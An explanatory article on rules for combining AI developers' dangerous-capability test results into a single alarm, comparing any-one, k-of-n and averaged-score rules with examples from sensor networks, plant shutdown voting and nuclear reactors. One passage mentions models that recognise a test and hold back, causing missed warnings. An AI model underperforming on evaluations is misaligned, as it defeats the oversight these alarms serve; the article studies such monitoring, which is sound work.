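# Combining AI warning indicators into one alarm: any-one, k-of-n and averaged-score rules

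## What an AI alarm is and three ways to trigger one

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. An AI alarm combines the results of many such tests into one yes-or-no signal of whether a stated response, such as further testing or added safeguards, is due. Depending on the rule chosen for combining the results, the alarm might go off when any single result looks dangerous, when several do, or when the results look dangerous on average. The same scores can trigger the alarm under one of these rules but not another.

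### Indicators, thresholds and alarms

An indicator is one measured quantity that a developer watches for signs of danger, usually a model's score on a test. Developers largely agree on which domains to watch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists three: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyber attacks; and autonomous behaviour, such as a model automating AI research or pursuing aims its developers never intended. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives example tests for each. In biology, a model answers troubleshooting questions about virology, and testers compare its score with that of medical professionals. In cybersecurity, it attempts "capture the flag" exercises, which typically require it to break into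 a practice system and retrieve hidden text. For autonomy, it attempts research-engineering tasks, and testers scale its results against expert human solutions.

A threshold is the reading at which an indicator, or a combined score, counts as a warning. On the virology questions, a developer might set it at a PhD-level expert's score. This differs from a capability threshold, which is a developer's written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The test score is evidence about the capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Capability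 thresholds leave out much of what determines whether harm follows, including who the attackers are. A correct alarm therefore means that the model has a dangerous ability, which is not enough to predict a disaster.

An alarm can trigger different responses, the mildest of which is more testing. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers may investigate at once when quick automated tests show an unexpected jump, and may tighten security for the rest of the training run if closer tests confirm it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places "alert thresholds" ahead of the capability levels that worry the company, early enough to flag a model that may reach such a level before its next full assessment. After an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to that level and forms a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if the model turns out to be far from the level,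 the plan can be to move the alert threshold.

Several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A stronger response is to hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting a release among the shared elements. For the gravest risks, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also calls for rollback and shutdown to remain available.

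One threshold would be enough for an alarm with one indicator, but even a single domain can give mixed readings. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to completing multi-stage laboratory work. A developer with both results could easily have one indicator above its threshold and one below. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) still treated how several thresholds should work together as an open question.

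### The three rules

Suppose n indicators have readings x₁ to xₙ and share a threshold t. Let uᵢ equal 1 when xᵢ is above t, and 0 otherwise, so that the sum of the u's is the number of readings above t.

| Rule | The alarm fires when | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | at least one indicator crosses its threshold | u₁ + … + uₙ ≥ 1 |
| k-of-n | at least k indicators cross their thresholds | u₁ + … + uₙ ≥ k |
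| Averaged-score | the mean of the readings crosses one threshold, c | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n > c |

An averaged score can also weight some indicators more than others, in which case the formula becomes (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) > c.

Engineers have long used these rules in sensor networks, where many devices report to a centre that decides whether, for example, an aircraft is present. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) describes the any-one and k-of-n rules as voting rules and the averaged-score rule as a sum, which is the mean multiplied by the fixed number n.

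The any-one rule is k-of-n with k set to 1. Setting k to n gives an all-of-n rule, which triggers the alarm only when every indicator has crossed its threshold. Each k-of-n rule depends only on the k-th highest reading, which is the highest reading under any-one and the lowest under all-of-n. An average depends on how high every reading is, as well as on whether it crossed.

The rules can disagree about the same readings. Suppose three indicators are measured on a scale where 0 is the average for harmless models and each unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Each indicator has a threshold of 1.645. The mean of the three readings varies less than a single reading, so its threshold can be lower, here 0.95.

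| Readings | Any-one | 2-of-3 | Averaged-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4, 0.3, −0.6 | fires | silent | silent (mean 0.70) |
| 1.9, 1.7, −1.2 | fires | fires | silent (mean 0.80) |
| 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 | silent | silent | fires (mean 1.20) |

In the last row no indicator has crossed its own threshold, and the averaged-score alarm fires all the same.

### False alarms and missed warnings

At each assessment the danger is either present or absent, and the alarm either fires or stays silent. This gives four possible outcomes, two of which are errors.

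| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm fires | Detection | False alarm |
| Alarm stays silent | Missed warning | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the probability that the alarm fires when the danger is present, and one minus the detection rate is the probability of a missed warning. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the alarm fires at one assessment when the danger is absent. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score will overstate its ability and may cause a false alarm. A model that recognises a test and holds back can cause a missed warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models tell tests from real use more often than before.

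Neither rate means much alone, since an alarm that always fires never misses anything. Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, illustrates this with two people in a memory test. The first correctly recognises 70% of the items seen before and wrongly "recognises" 5% of new ones, while the second scores 75% and 24%. Sensitivity is usually measured by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average reading with the signal and the average without it. It is about 2.2 for the first person and 1.4 for the second, so the first has the better memory, and the second recognises more old items mostly because they are readier to say yes.

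Moving a threshold changes this readiness but not the sensitivity. For example, suppose one indicator's readings follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and a danger raises the reading by 3. With the threshold at 1.645, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the detection rate is 91%. Raising the threshold to 2.326 cuts false alarms to 1%, but detection falls to 75%. Lowering it to 1.282 raises detection to 96% but doubles false alarms to 10%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the alarm along its curve, whereas greater sensitivity gives a higher curve, with more detections at the same false-alarm rate.

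Changing the rule can make both false alarms and missed dangers rarer, even with the same tests and the same readings. Suppose a danger raises two independent indicators by 1 each. The any-one rule, with thresholds of 1.645, has a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a detection rate of 45%. Switching to an averaged-score rule with a threshold of 0.99 lowers the false-alarm rate to 8% and raises the detection rate to 50%.

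A fair way to compare rules is to set them to the same false-alarm rate and see which detects more. This follows the Neyman-Pearson approach, which caps one kind of error and makes the other as small as possible. The right cap depends on the base rate (the share of assessments in which the danger is present) and on how harmful each kind of error is.

### Narrow and broad dangers

The averaged-score rule did better in that comparison because the danger raised both indicators. If a danger raises only one of them, by 3, the any-one rule does better. With both rules set to a false-alarm rate of 8%, the any-one rule detects this danger 90% of the time and the averaged-score rule 76%, because averaging in the unaffected indicator makes the increase smaller.

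A narrow danger is a dangerous capability that raises one indicator, or the few in its own domain. A broad danger is a rise in capability that raises most indicators at once. Sensor engineers can often ignore the difference because their devices all observe the same phenomenon, such as an aircraft or a radio signal. Kallas cites several studies of such sensor networks in which rules that combine full readings outperform rules that only count votes. An AI developer's virology and hacking tests measure different capabilities, so the result applies only to dangers that show up in both.

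Much of the evidence from ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggests that a developer should expect broad rises. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single common factor explained 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the share at 79.4% in a set of economic benchmarks for frontier models. Both shares are large, but a pool that ranges from weak to strong models tends to produce a large common factor, and neither study used a set of tests for dangerous abilities.

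Models also show signs of specialisation. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) summarises an analysis by Krakauer of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, which found that the common factor's share fell from as much as 92% to roughly 64% as models specialised in reasoning appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a second pattern beneath the general one, in which models are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

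An averaged score can still work when models are strong in one field and weak in another. If each new model keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses at a higher level, the indicators rise together. The average is less reliable when one field moves and the others stay where they were. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found signs of both patterns in six systems from Google and OpenAI. The systems' profiles had remarkably similar shapes, but Google's Gemini 3 models stood out for selective gains in planning and cognitive control rather than higher ability overall.

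Dangerous capabilities seem especially likely to advance at different rates. CSIS argues that cyber ability is ahead of the rest because developers train models heavily on code, whose results are easy to check, and because an attack can take place entirely online. Biological and nuclear weapons still require materials and facilities that no model supplies. The clearest example of a narrow capability may be a model trained mainly on biological sequences, which could be useless at hacking and unremarkable on every general benchmark. Some developers exempt models below a certain amount of training computation from dangerous-capability testing, but the Frontier Model Forum gives models trained on biological data as an example of those that should get a closer look anyway.

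### An example with eight domains

A simple model lets us calculate how each rule performs. A developer watches eight domains with one indicator each, for example biological weapons, chemical weapons, nuclear weapons, cyber attack, manipulation, automated AI research, deception and self-replication. When no danger is present, each indicator's readings follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In practice, the developer would have to estimate that curve from AI models it had already judged safe. The readings are independent, so a high score by chance in one domain doesn't make a high score in another more likely. A common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several indicators wrong at once, would break this assumption.

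Each indicator has a threshold of 1.645, which a harmless model exceeds by chance 5% of the time. The danger comes in two forms:

| | Effect on the readings | Chance that an affected indicator crosses 1.645 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow danger | one reading rises by 3, seven stay the same | 91% |
| Broad danger | all eight readings rise by 1 | 26% |

The sizes are illustrative. With these sizes, the narrow danger is obvious in its own domain and invisible elsewhere. The broad danger is faint in every domain, so any one indicator misses it about three times in four, and detecting it depends on combining all eight readings. Any alarm that fires while a danger is present counts as a detection, even if chance raised a reading in a domain the danger doesn't affect.

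## Alarms that fire when any single indicator crosses its threshold

Under the any-one rule, a low reading in one domain can't cancel a high one in another. This suits indicators that measure different dangers. A model that fails every hacking exercise may still excel at virology, so its hacking score is no reason to discount its virology score. The developer also learns which domain set off the alarm and can start the follow-up there.

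The any-one rule does worse when every indicator measures the same thing. *Average Error Probability in Wireless Sensor Networks With Imperfect Sensing and Communication* (Nardelli, Ramezanipour and colleagues, 2015) modelled three sensors reporting on one signal, which was above its danger level about an eighth of the time. The any-one rule was wrong 38% of the time, compared with 13% for a majority vote, largely because it took only one mistaken report to cause a false alarm.

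AI developers often run several tests within one domain, each with its own threshold. In its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic set a benchmark of "notable capability" at 0.80 for two long virology tasks. The model scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other. On a separate set of virology questions, it scored 0.47, above the benchmark of 0.221, which was the experts' average. An any-one alarm would fire on these results even though the 0.77 fell short of its benchmark.

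### How false alarms add up

Suppose the model is harmless and each indicator has a probability p of crossing its threshold by chance. An indicator stays below its threshold with probability 1 − p. Because the readings are independent, all n stay below with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The alarm fires in every other case:

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight indicators that each misfire on 5% of harmless models, the alarm would go off for 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%, of harmless models. This false-alarm rate passes 50% with fourteen indicators and reaches 92% with fifty. Nardelli and colleagues show that as the number of sensors grows without limit, the false-alarm rate approaches 100% and the rate of missed warnings approaches zero.

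Repeating one test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding indicators does. *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* looks at a bowel-cancer test that wrongly flags 2% of healthy people each time. It estimates that about 18% of people who are healthy at 50 will get at least one false positive by 74 if they take the test every two years, and about 30% if they take it every year. The formula gives a somewhat higher figure for two-yearly testing, 23% over 13 rounds, perhaps because some people develop growths during those years, which makes a positive result correct.

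When indicators have different error rates, the noisiest can account for most of the false alarms. Seven indicators that each misfire 1% of the time produce a combined false-alarm rate of 6.8%. Adding an eighth that misfires 20% of the time raises it to 25%.

### Tightening the thresholds

The usual repair is to make each indicator harder to set off. The developer chooses an acceptable overall rate, α, sets the formula equal to it and solves for p. The result is the Šidák correction:

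p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

To hold the overall false-alarm rate at 5% with eight indicators, the Šidák correction lets each misfire only 0.64% of the time, which raises its threshold from 1.645 to 2.49. This correction is exact only for independent readings. The Bonferroni correction divides α by n, which gives 0.625% and a threshold of 2.50. Because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, it keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even when the readings aren't independent. If chance tends to push the readings up together, both corrections are stricter than they need to be.

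Stricter thresholds miss more real dangers. An indicator that a danger raises by 3 crosses 1.645 91% of the time, but crosses 2.49 only about 70% of the time. The loss grows with the number of indicators:

| Indicators | False-alarm rate with thresholds at 1.645 | Threshold that holds the overall rate at 5% | Chance that an indicator raised by 3 crosses the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 91% |
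| 4 | 19% | 2.23 | 78% |
| 8 | 34% | 2.49 | 70% |
| 20 | 64% | 2.80 | 58% |
| 50 | 92% | 3.08 | 47% |
| 100 | 99% | 3.28 | 39% |

The developer can divide the 5% unequally. If biological weapons are the greatest worry, the biological weapons indicator could get 2% and the other seven could share the remaining 3%. It would then have an 83% chance of detecting a 3-point rise, while the chance for each of the others would drop to about 64%.

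Both corrections depend on a good estimate of how much each indicator varies among harmless models. If one indicator varies twice as much as the developer believes, it crosses the 2.49 threshold about 11% of the time, and the overall false-alarm rate nearly triples to 15%. A developer with only a few earlier models for comparison could easily make a mistake of this size.

### Best-of-several scores as a hidden any-one rule

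A single indicator can contain an any-one rule. Testers may give a model 30 attempts at a hacking exercise and count it as solved if any attempt works, a measure called pass@30. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% by this measure on Cybench, a set of such exercises. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines the chance of at least one success in m attempts as 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ, where s is the probability that each attempt succeeds. This is the false-alarm formula with attempts in place of indicators.

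Developers take the best of several results because a weak prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability that an attacker would find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to connect a model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". Some developers also take the highest score across snapshots (copies of the model saved during training), as Anthropic did for many of its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6.

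The highest of several scores also tends to have benefited most from luck. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimate that picking the highest score adds 0.9 percentage points to the leading result of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 programming tasks. Their estimates for the leading result range from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks.

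Those amounts could matter for a model close to a threshold. Suppose the developer in the eight-domain example takes the best of five attempts on every indicator, and luck affects each attempt separately. There are then 40 chances for a false alarm instead of eight, so with thresholds still at 2.49 the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 23%. Bringing it back to 5% requires raising the thresholds to 3.02.

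Detection improves in this case. A real 3-point rise appears in all five attempts, and at least one of them crosses the threshold of 3.02 about 97% of the time, compared with 70% for a single attempt with a threshold of 2.49. The extra attempts help as long as the developer accounts for them when setting the threshold.

Real attempts are rarely fully independent, which makes the right correction harder to find. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) consider a company that privately tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best score. Depending on how closely the versions' scores move together, the 27 versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent attempts. If the scores always moved together, they would need no correction.

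A developer can also easily overestimate how alike the versions are. In one family of models that Yang and Chen examined, the correlation was 0.90 across individual answers but only 0.46 for the overall score, because most of the luck in that score came from one small mathematics test. Estimating the luck another way gave an overall correlation of 0.92. A developer therefore has to estimate the correlation for the score it compares with the threshold, and even then the estimate may depend on the method.

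Adding attempts eventually stops helping. Suppose a dangerous model solves a hacking exercise on 10% of attempts and a harmless one on 1%:

| Attempts | Dangerous model solves it at least once | Harmless model solves it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% |

With 30 attempts, the alarm rarely misses the dangerous model but also flags a quarter of harmless ones. With 300, nearly every model has at least one success, so a success is almost no evidence of danger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. If an attack method works 90% of the time on dangerous and safe models alike, its result is no evidence either way. If it works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine.

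Guessing is a particular problem for tests with few possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues found that a model could solve every problem in a probability test given 8,192 attempts at each, but the test had only 30 different answers. Random guessing among 30 answers would find the right one within 100 attempts 97% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32 attempts for this reason.

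However, an alarm triggered by a rare success can still be correct. Software can attack a server repeatedly, and one success in 30 tries is enough to break in. But if only one of 30 protocols for growing a virus works, someone would have to test them in a laboratory to find it. Pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, is therefore a more realistic measure of danger in hacking than in biology.

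Testers can limit the problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends this, along with reporting the success rate per attempt beside the cumulative rate. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. A developer could add a similar safeguard by choosing its strongest snapshot on half the questions and calculating the indicator from only the other half.

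### When the alarm is always on

The main objection to the any-one rule is that developers keep adding tests, and with enough tests the alarm will fire for every model. Some of these alarms will be due to chance, but recent models are also permanently above the thresholds on many tests. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests, and that these could no longer provide meaningful signals about future models. On the virology questions with a benchmark of 0.221, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview all scored at least 0.47. An alarm that included those questions would fire for all three models, whether or not there was a new danger in another domain.

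Constant alarms also wear out the people who should respond. Studies cited in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* suggest that patients who get a false positive are less likely to attend later screening.

Tighter thresholds work well against chance alarms, though they also reduce detection, as already described. They do little when every new model gets nearly full marks on a test. The developer then needs a harder test, which may not exist. When Mythos Preview saturated many of the most objective tests, Anthropic had to rely more on performance trends and reports from its own staff, neither of which is easy to turn into an indicator with a fixed threshold.

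Another reply is to use fewer and better indicators. Cutting the eight domains to four would raise the chance of detecting a 3-point rise in a remaining domain from 70% to 78%, but it would leave four dangers unwatched. It makes more sense to drop tests that duplicate others in the same domain and improve the rest. If the same danger raised a better test's score by 4 points instead of 3, an indicator with a threshold of 2.49 would detect it 93% of the time. Judging by Kaur's figures, such gains can be large. A single failed run of the attack method that works on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones can provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark. This assumes that a dangerous model answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts and a safe one half as often.

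The most promising reply may be to keep the eight thresholds at 1.645 but have a first crossing lead only to a second test in the same domain, with new questions and the same error rates. The full response follows if the model crosses again. A harmless model then triggers the full response 2% of the time, and a 3-point rise crosses the threshold on both tests 83% of the time. Both figures are better than the 5% and 70% that come from tightening the thresholds, but about a third of harmless models need a second round of testing.

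Anthropic already runs some of its most expensive tests only on certain models, though it doesn't use an any-one alarm to choose those models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) allows it to skip uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that don't advance the frontier of capability. Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 4.8 because Mythos Preview was more capable, even though Opus 4.8 had crossed some of the benchmark thresholds. A second test can correct the first only if its errors are largely independent of the first test's errors. If the answers to the original questions had leaked into the training data, running the same questions again would probably repeat the false alarm.

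## Alarms that need several indicators to agree

A developer can also reduce false alarms by waiting to raise the alarm until a second or third indicator crosses its threshold. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and nuclear reactors have long used such rules, and they have formulas for how often each rule fails. Requiring agreement can make a system both safer and less prone to false alarms, but only when all the sensors that must agree respond to the same danger.

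### Voting in plant safety systems

Many plants have a safety system that shuts equipment down when a reading becomes dangerous. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes one with three pressure sensors, a controller and two shutdown valves. When the pressure reaches 48 bar, the system works if at least two sensors report it, the controller responds and at least one valve closes.

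Engineers write "2oo3" for these sensors and "1oo2" for the valves, where "oo" stands for "out of". The first number is how many devices must vote for a shutdown, and the second is how many there are. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a guide from a process-safety consultancy, covers the four most common arrangements. In 1oo1, a single device can shut the plant down. In 1oo2, either of two devices can, so this is an any-one rule. 2oo2 requires both devices to vote for a shutdown, and 2oo3 requires any two of the three.

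Such a system can fail to shut the plant down when it should, which is equivalent to a missed warning. For example, a valve may be jammed open without anyone noticing until a technician tests it or an emergency requires it to close. The system can also shut the plant down when nothing is wrong. Engineers call this a spurious trip, and it is equivalent to a false alarm. A broken wire can cause one, because most of these circuits treat a loss of power as a vote to shut down.

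Spurious trips do harm beyond lost production. Ye warns that operators who stop trusting a safety system may switch it off, and that each restart gives staff another chance to make a mistake. The trip itself can even be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving.

Protecting against one kind of failure often makes another more likely. Suppose a pipeline has two shutdown valves in series. If one jams in an emergency, the other can still stop the flow. But the second valve also doubles the opportunities for an unnecessary shutdown, because either valve can close at the wrong time.

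More generally, a k-of-n system still works if up to n − k devices fail to respond, and it avoids a spurious trip if up to k − 1 devices vote for a shutdown by mistake. A 2oo3 system is therefore the smallest that can tolerate one failure of each kind. A 2oo4 system tolerates two devices that fail to respond but only one mistaken vote. Ye points out that an industry technical report gives an incorrect spurious-trip formula for 2oo4.

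### How often each arrangement fails

The usual measure of missed shutdowns is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system won't work when an emergency occurs. Suppose each device develops hidden, dangerous faults at a constant rate λ, and technicians test it at intervals of τ and repair any fault they find. At time t after the last test, the chance that the device has failed is about λt. This chance rises steadily from zero to about λτ between tests, so its average is about λτ/2.

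A 1oo2 system fails only if both devices have failed, which has a probability of about (λt)² at time t after a test. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows that the average over a test interval τ is (λτ)²/3. Multiplying the two devices' averages would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because both devices are most likely to have failed towards the end of the interval. If technicians test the second device halfway between tests of the first, rather than testing both at the same time, the average probability of failure falls by 38%.

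A 2oo2 system fails if either device has failed, so its average is twice that of a single device, or λτ. A 2oo3 system fails if any two of its three devices have failed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, treat it as three 1oo2 pairs, each contributing (λτ)²/3, which gives a total of (λτ)². The same reasoning gives a formula for any k-of-n system:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ C(n, n − k + 1) × (λτ)^(n − k + 1) / (n − k + 2)

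Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j devices from n. The formula assumes that the devices are identical, fail independently and are tested at the same time, and that λτ is small. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives a typical rate of one dangerous fault per million hours, which makes λτ about 0.009 with yearly testing.

The rate of spurious trips depends on s, the rate at which each device falsely votes for a shutdown, and r, the time it takes to repair a device. A 1oo2 system trips at a rate of 2s because either device can trip it alone. A 2oo2 system trips only if one device votes falsely and the other does too before the first is repaired, so the rate is 2s × sr, or 2s²r. In a 2oo3 system, any of the three devices can be first and either of the other two can be second, so the rate is 3s × 2sr, or 6s²r.

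Kenexis gives example figures for all four arrangements. They match a device with 7.5 dangerous faults and 4.5 mistaken votes per million hours, yearly tests and three-day repairs:

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Example | Spurious-trip rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | 3.3% | s | one in 25 years |
| 1oo2 | (λτ)²/3 | 0.14% | 2s | one in 13 years |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 6.6% | 2s²r | one in 39,000 years |
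| 2oo3 | (λτ)² | 0.43% | 6s²r | one in 13,000 years |

With these figures, λτ is 7.5 per million hours times 8,760 hours, or 0.0657. Squaring it gives the 0.43% for 2oo3.

The table shows why 2oo3 became a common compromise. Adding a second device reduces one kind of failure but doubles the other, while using three devices and requiring two votes reduces both. Compared with a single device, 2oo3 fails in an emergency about an eighth as often and trips spuriously about 1/500 as often. It is still three times as likely as 1oo2 to fail in an emergency, has three times as many spurious trips as 2oo2, and needs the most equipment. Kenexis recommends a single device wherever that is good enough, and describes 2oo3 as popular where a plant needs high safety but can't tolerate the spurious trips of 1oo2.

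The intervals of thousands of years shouldn't be taken literally, because they leave out faults that affect several devices at once, which engineers estimate with a "beta factor". Voting among sensors also doesn't make the rest of the system more reliable. In an example from Lundteigen, which again ignores shared faults, three sensors in a 2oo3 arrangement account for about 10% of the total probability of failure on demand, the single controller for 59% and the two valves for 31%. An AI developer with an excellent rule for combining indicators could likewise be unprepared if nobody acts on the alarm.

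### How nuclear reactors combine votes

Nuclear reactors use voting separately for each measured quantity. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training manual from the US nuclear regulator, describes the pressure alarm in pressurised water reactors. Four separate channels measure the pressure. The reactor keeps running if only one channel measures more than 2,385 pounds per square inch, but if a second does too, a circuit breaker opens and the control rods fall into the core, which stops the nuclear reaction.

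Two independent sets of circuits count these votes. Either set can shut the reactor down (a one-out-of-two, or 1oo2, rule), so a fault in one doesn't prevent a shutdown.

Other quantities have their own votes:

| Condition | Votes needed for a shutdown |
|---|---|
| Reactor power above 109% | two of four |
| Pressure above 2,385 pounds per square inch | two of four |
| Water level above 92% in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure | two of three |
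| Water level below 11.5% in a steam generator | two of three in any one generator |

Any one of these votes can shut down the reactor. If two channels measure excessive pressure, the reactor shuts down even if its power and water levels are normal. The reactor therefore uses a k-of-n rule among sensors that measure the same quantity, and an any-one rule across different quantities. It also shuts down if two sensors detect low water in one steam generator, even if the levels in the other generators are normal.

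The number of votes needed can also depend on how dangerous the situation is. The reactor's coolant flows through several loops, each with three flow sensors. Between about 10% and 39% of full power, the reactor shuts down only if the flow is low in at least two loops. Above 39%, low flow in a single loop is enough.

One of the shutdown rules does require different quantities to agree. It applies when more steam is leaving a steam generator than water is entering it and the water level is also low. Both are signs that the reactor may lose its means of getting rid of heat. The reactor also shuts down if the water level alone becomes very low, so agreement isn't always necessary.

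### Two of eight indicators

The formulas for plant equipment are approximations for devices that rarely fail. AI indicators can be wrong much more often, so it is better to calculate the exact probability. If each of n independent indicators crosses its threshold with probability p, the binomial formula gives the probability that at least k do:

P(alarm) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

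Each term is the probability that exactly j indicators cross. In the eight-domain example, every indicator has a threshold of 1.645, and a harmless model has a probability p of 5% of crossing each one. The probability that none cross is 66.34%, and the probability that exactly one does is 27.93%. The remaining 5.7% is the false-alarm rate of a rule that requires at least two of the eight. The any-one rule has a false-alarm rate of 34%, so requiring a second indicator prevents five out of six false alarms without changing any thresholds.

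The cost depends on the kind of danger. As before, a narrow danger raises one indicator by 3, and a broad danger raises all eight by 1:

| Indicators that have to cross | False-alarm rate | Detection of the narrow danger | Detection of the broad danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 34% | 94% | 91% |
| 2 of 8 | 5.7% | 28% | 66% |
| 3 of 8 | 0.6% | 4% | 35% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 13% |

Requiring two indicators cuts detection of the narrow danger from 94% to 28%, and every detection depends on at least one unaffected indicator crossing its threshold by accident. The affected indicator crosses its threshold 91% of the time, and at least one of the seven unaffected indicators crosses by accident 30% of the time. Both happen 27.5% of the time. The other 0.4% comes from cases in which the affected indicator stays below its threshold and two others cross by accident.

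An even higher virology score would hardly make the alarm more likely to fire. If a model were certain to cross the virology threshold but unremarkable at everything else, a 2-of-8 alarm would fire only 30% of the time, and a 3-of-8 alarm 4% of the time.

Better tests could make detection worse. Suppose the developer improves the seven other tests so that each misfires 1% of the time instead of 5%, while the virology indicator still crosses its threshold 91% of the time. Detection of a dangerous virology model then falls from 28% to 6%, because the alarm needs a second indicator to cross and the other seven now cross by accident less often. If they never misfired, the detection rate would be zero.

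The 2-of-8 rule does much better if the danger affects two indicators. A model with advanced knowledge of chemistry and biology might raise both the chemical and the biological weapons indicators by 3. The alarm would then detect it 87% of the time, usually without any accidental crossings. For reliable detection, k should be no higher than the number of indicators that the narrowest important danger would raise, which leaves only the any-one rule if that number is one.

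The k-of-n rule detects the broad danger more often than the narrow one, because every indicator has some chance of crossing its threshold. Requiring two crossings still detects the broad danger 66% of the time, so the rule is a reasonable choice for a developer who is mainly worried about general increases in ability. However, a developer who tested it only on models that improved across the board would overestimate how well it detects narrow dangers.

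### When disagreement is the warning

The 2oo3 arrangement works so well in plants because the three sensors are copies of one another. If the pressure is too high, all three should report it. The same vote has a very different effect when three indicators measure different dangers. Suppose each indicator misfires 5% of the time and crosses its threshold 91% of the time when its own danger is present:

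| Rule | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 5% | 91% |
| 2-of-3, all measuring the same danger | 0.7% | 98% |
| 2-of-3, each measuring a different danger, one of which is present | 0.7% | 9% |

Among copies, the vote reduces both false alarms and missed warnings. Among indicators of different dangers, it misses nine out of ten.

Even with three copies, a 2-of-3 vote detects a danger more often than a single indicator only if each copy detects it more than half the time. If the danger is so faint that each copy crosses its threshold only 26% of the time, requiring two of them reduces detection to 17%.

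The meaning of disagreement also depends on whether the indicators measure the same danger. Suppose one of three indicators is above its threshold and two are below. If all three measure the same danger, this result lowers the odds that the danger is present by a factor of about six, since the high reading is probably a mistake. If they measure three different dangers, one of which may be present, the same result raises the odds of danger by a factor of about six, because the two low readings are little evidence against a danger that neither indicator measures.

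Plant engineers can therefore use disagreement to find faults. According to the NRC, a status lamp in newer Westinghouse reactors flashes when the two sets of safety circuits disagree. But disagreement between two devices doesn't show which one is wrong. Torres-Echeverria (2009) notes in *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems* that this makes it hard for a two-channel system to keep a fault from affecting its output, whereas with three channels the majority is more likely to be right.

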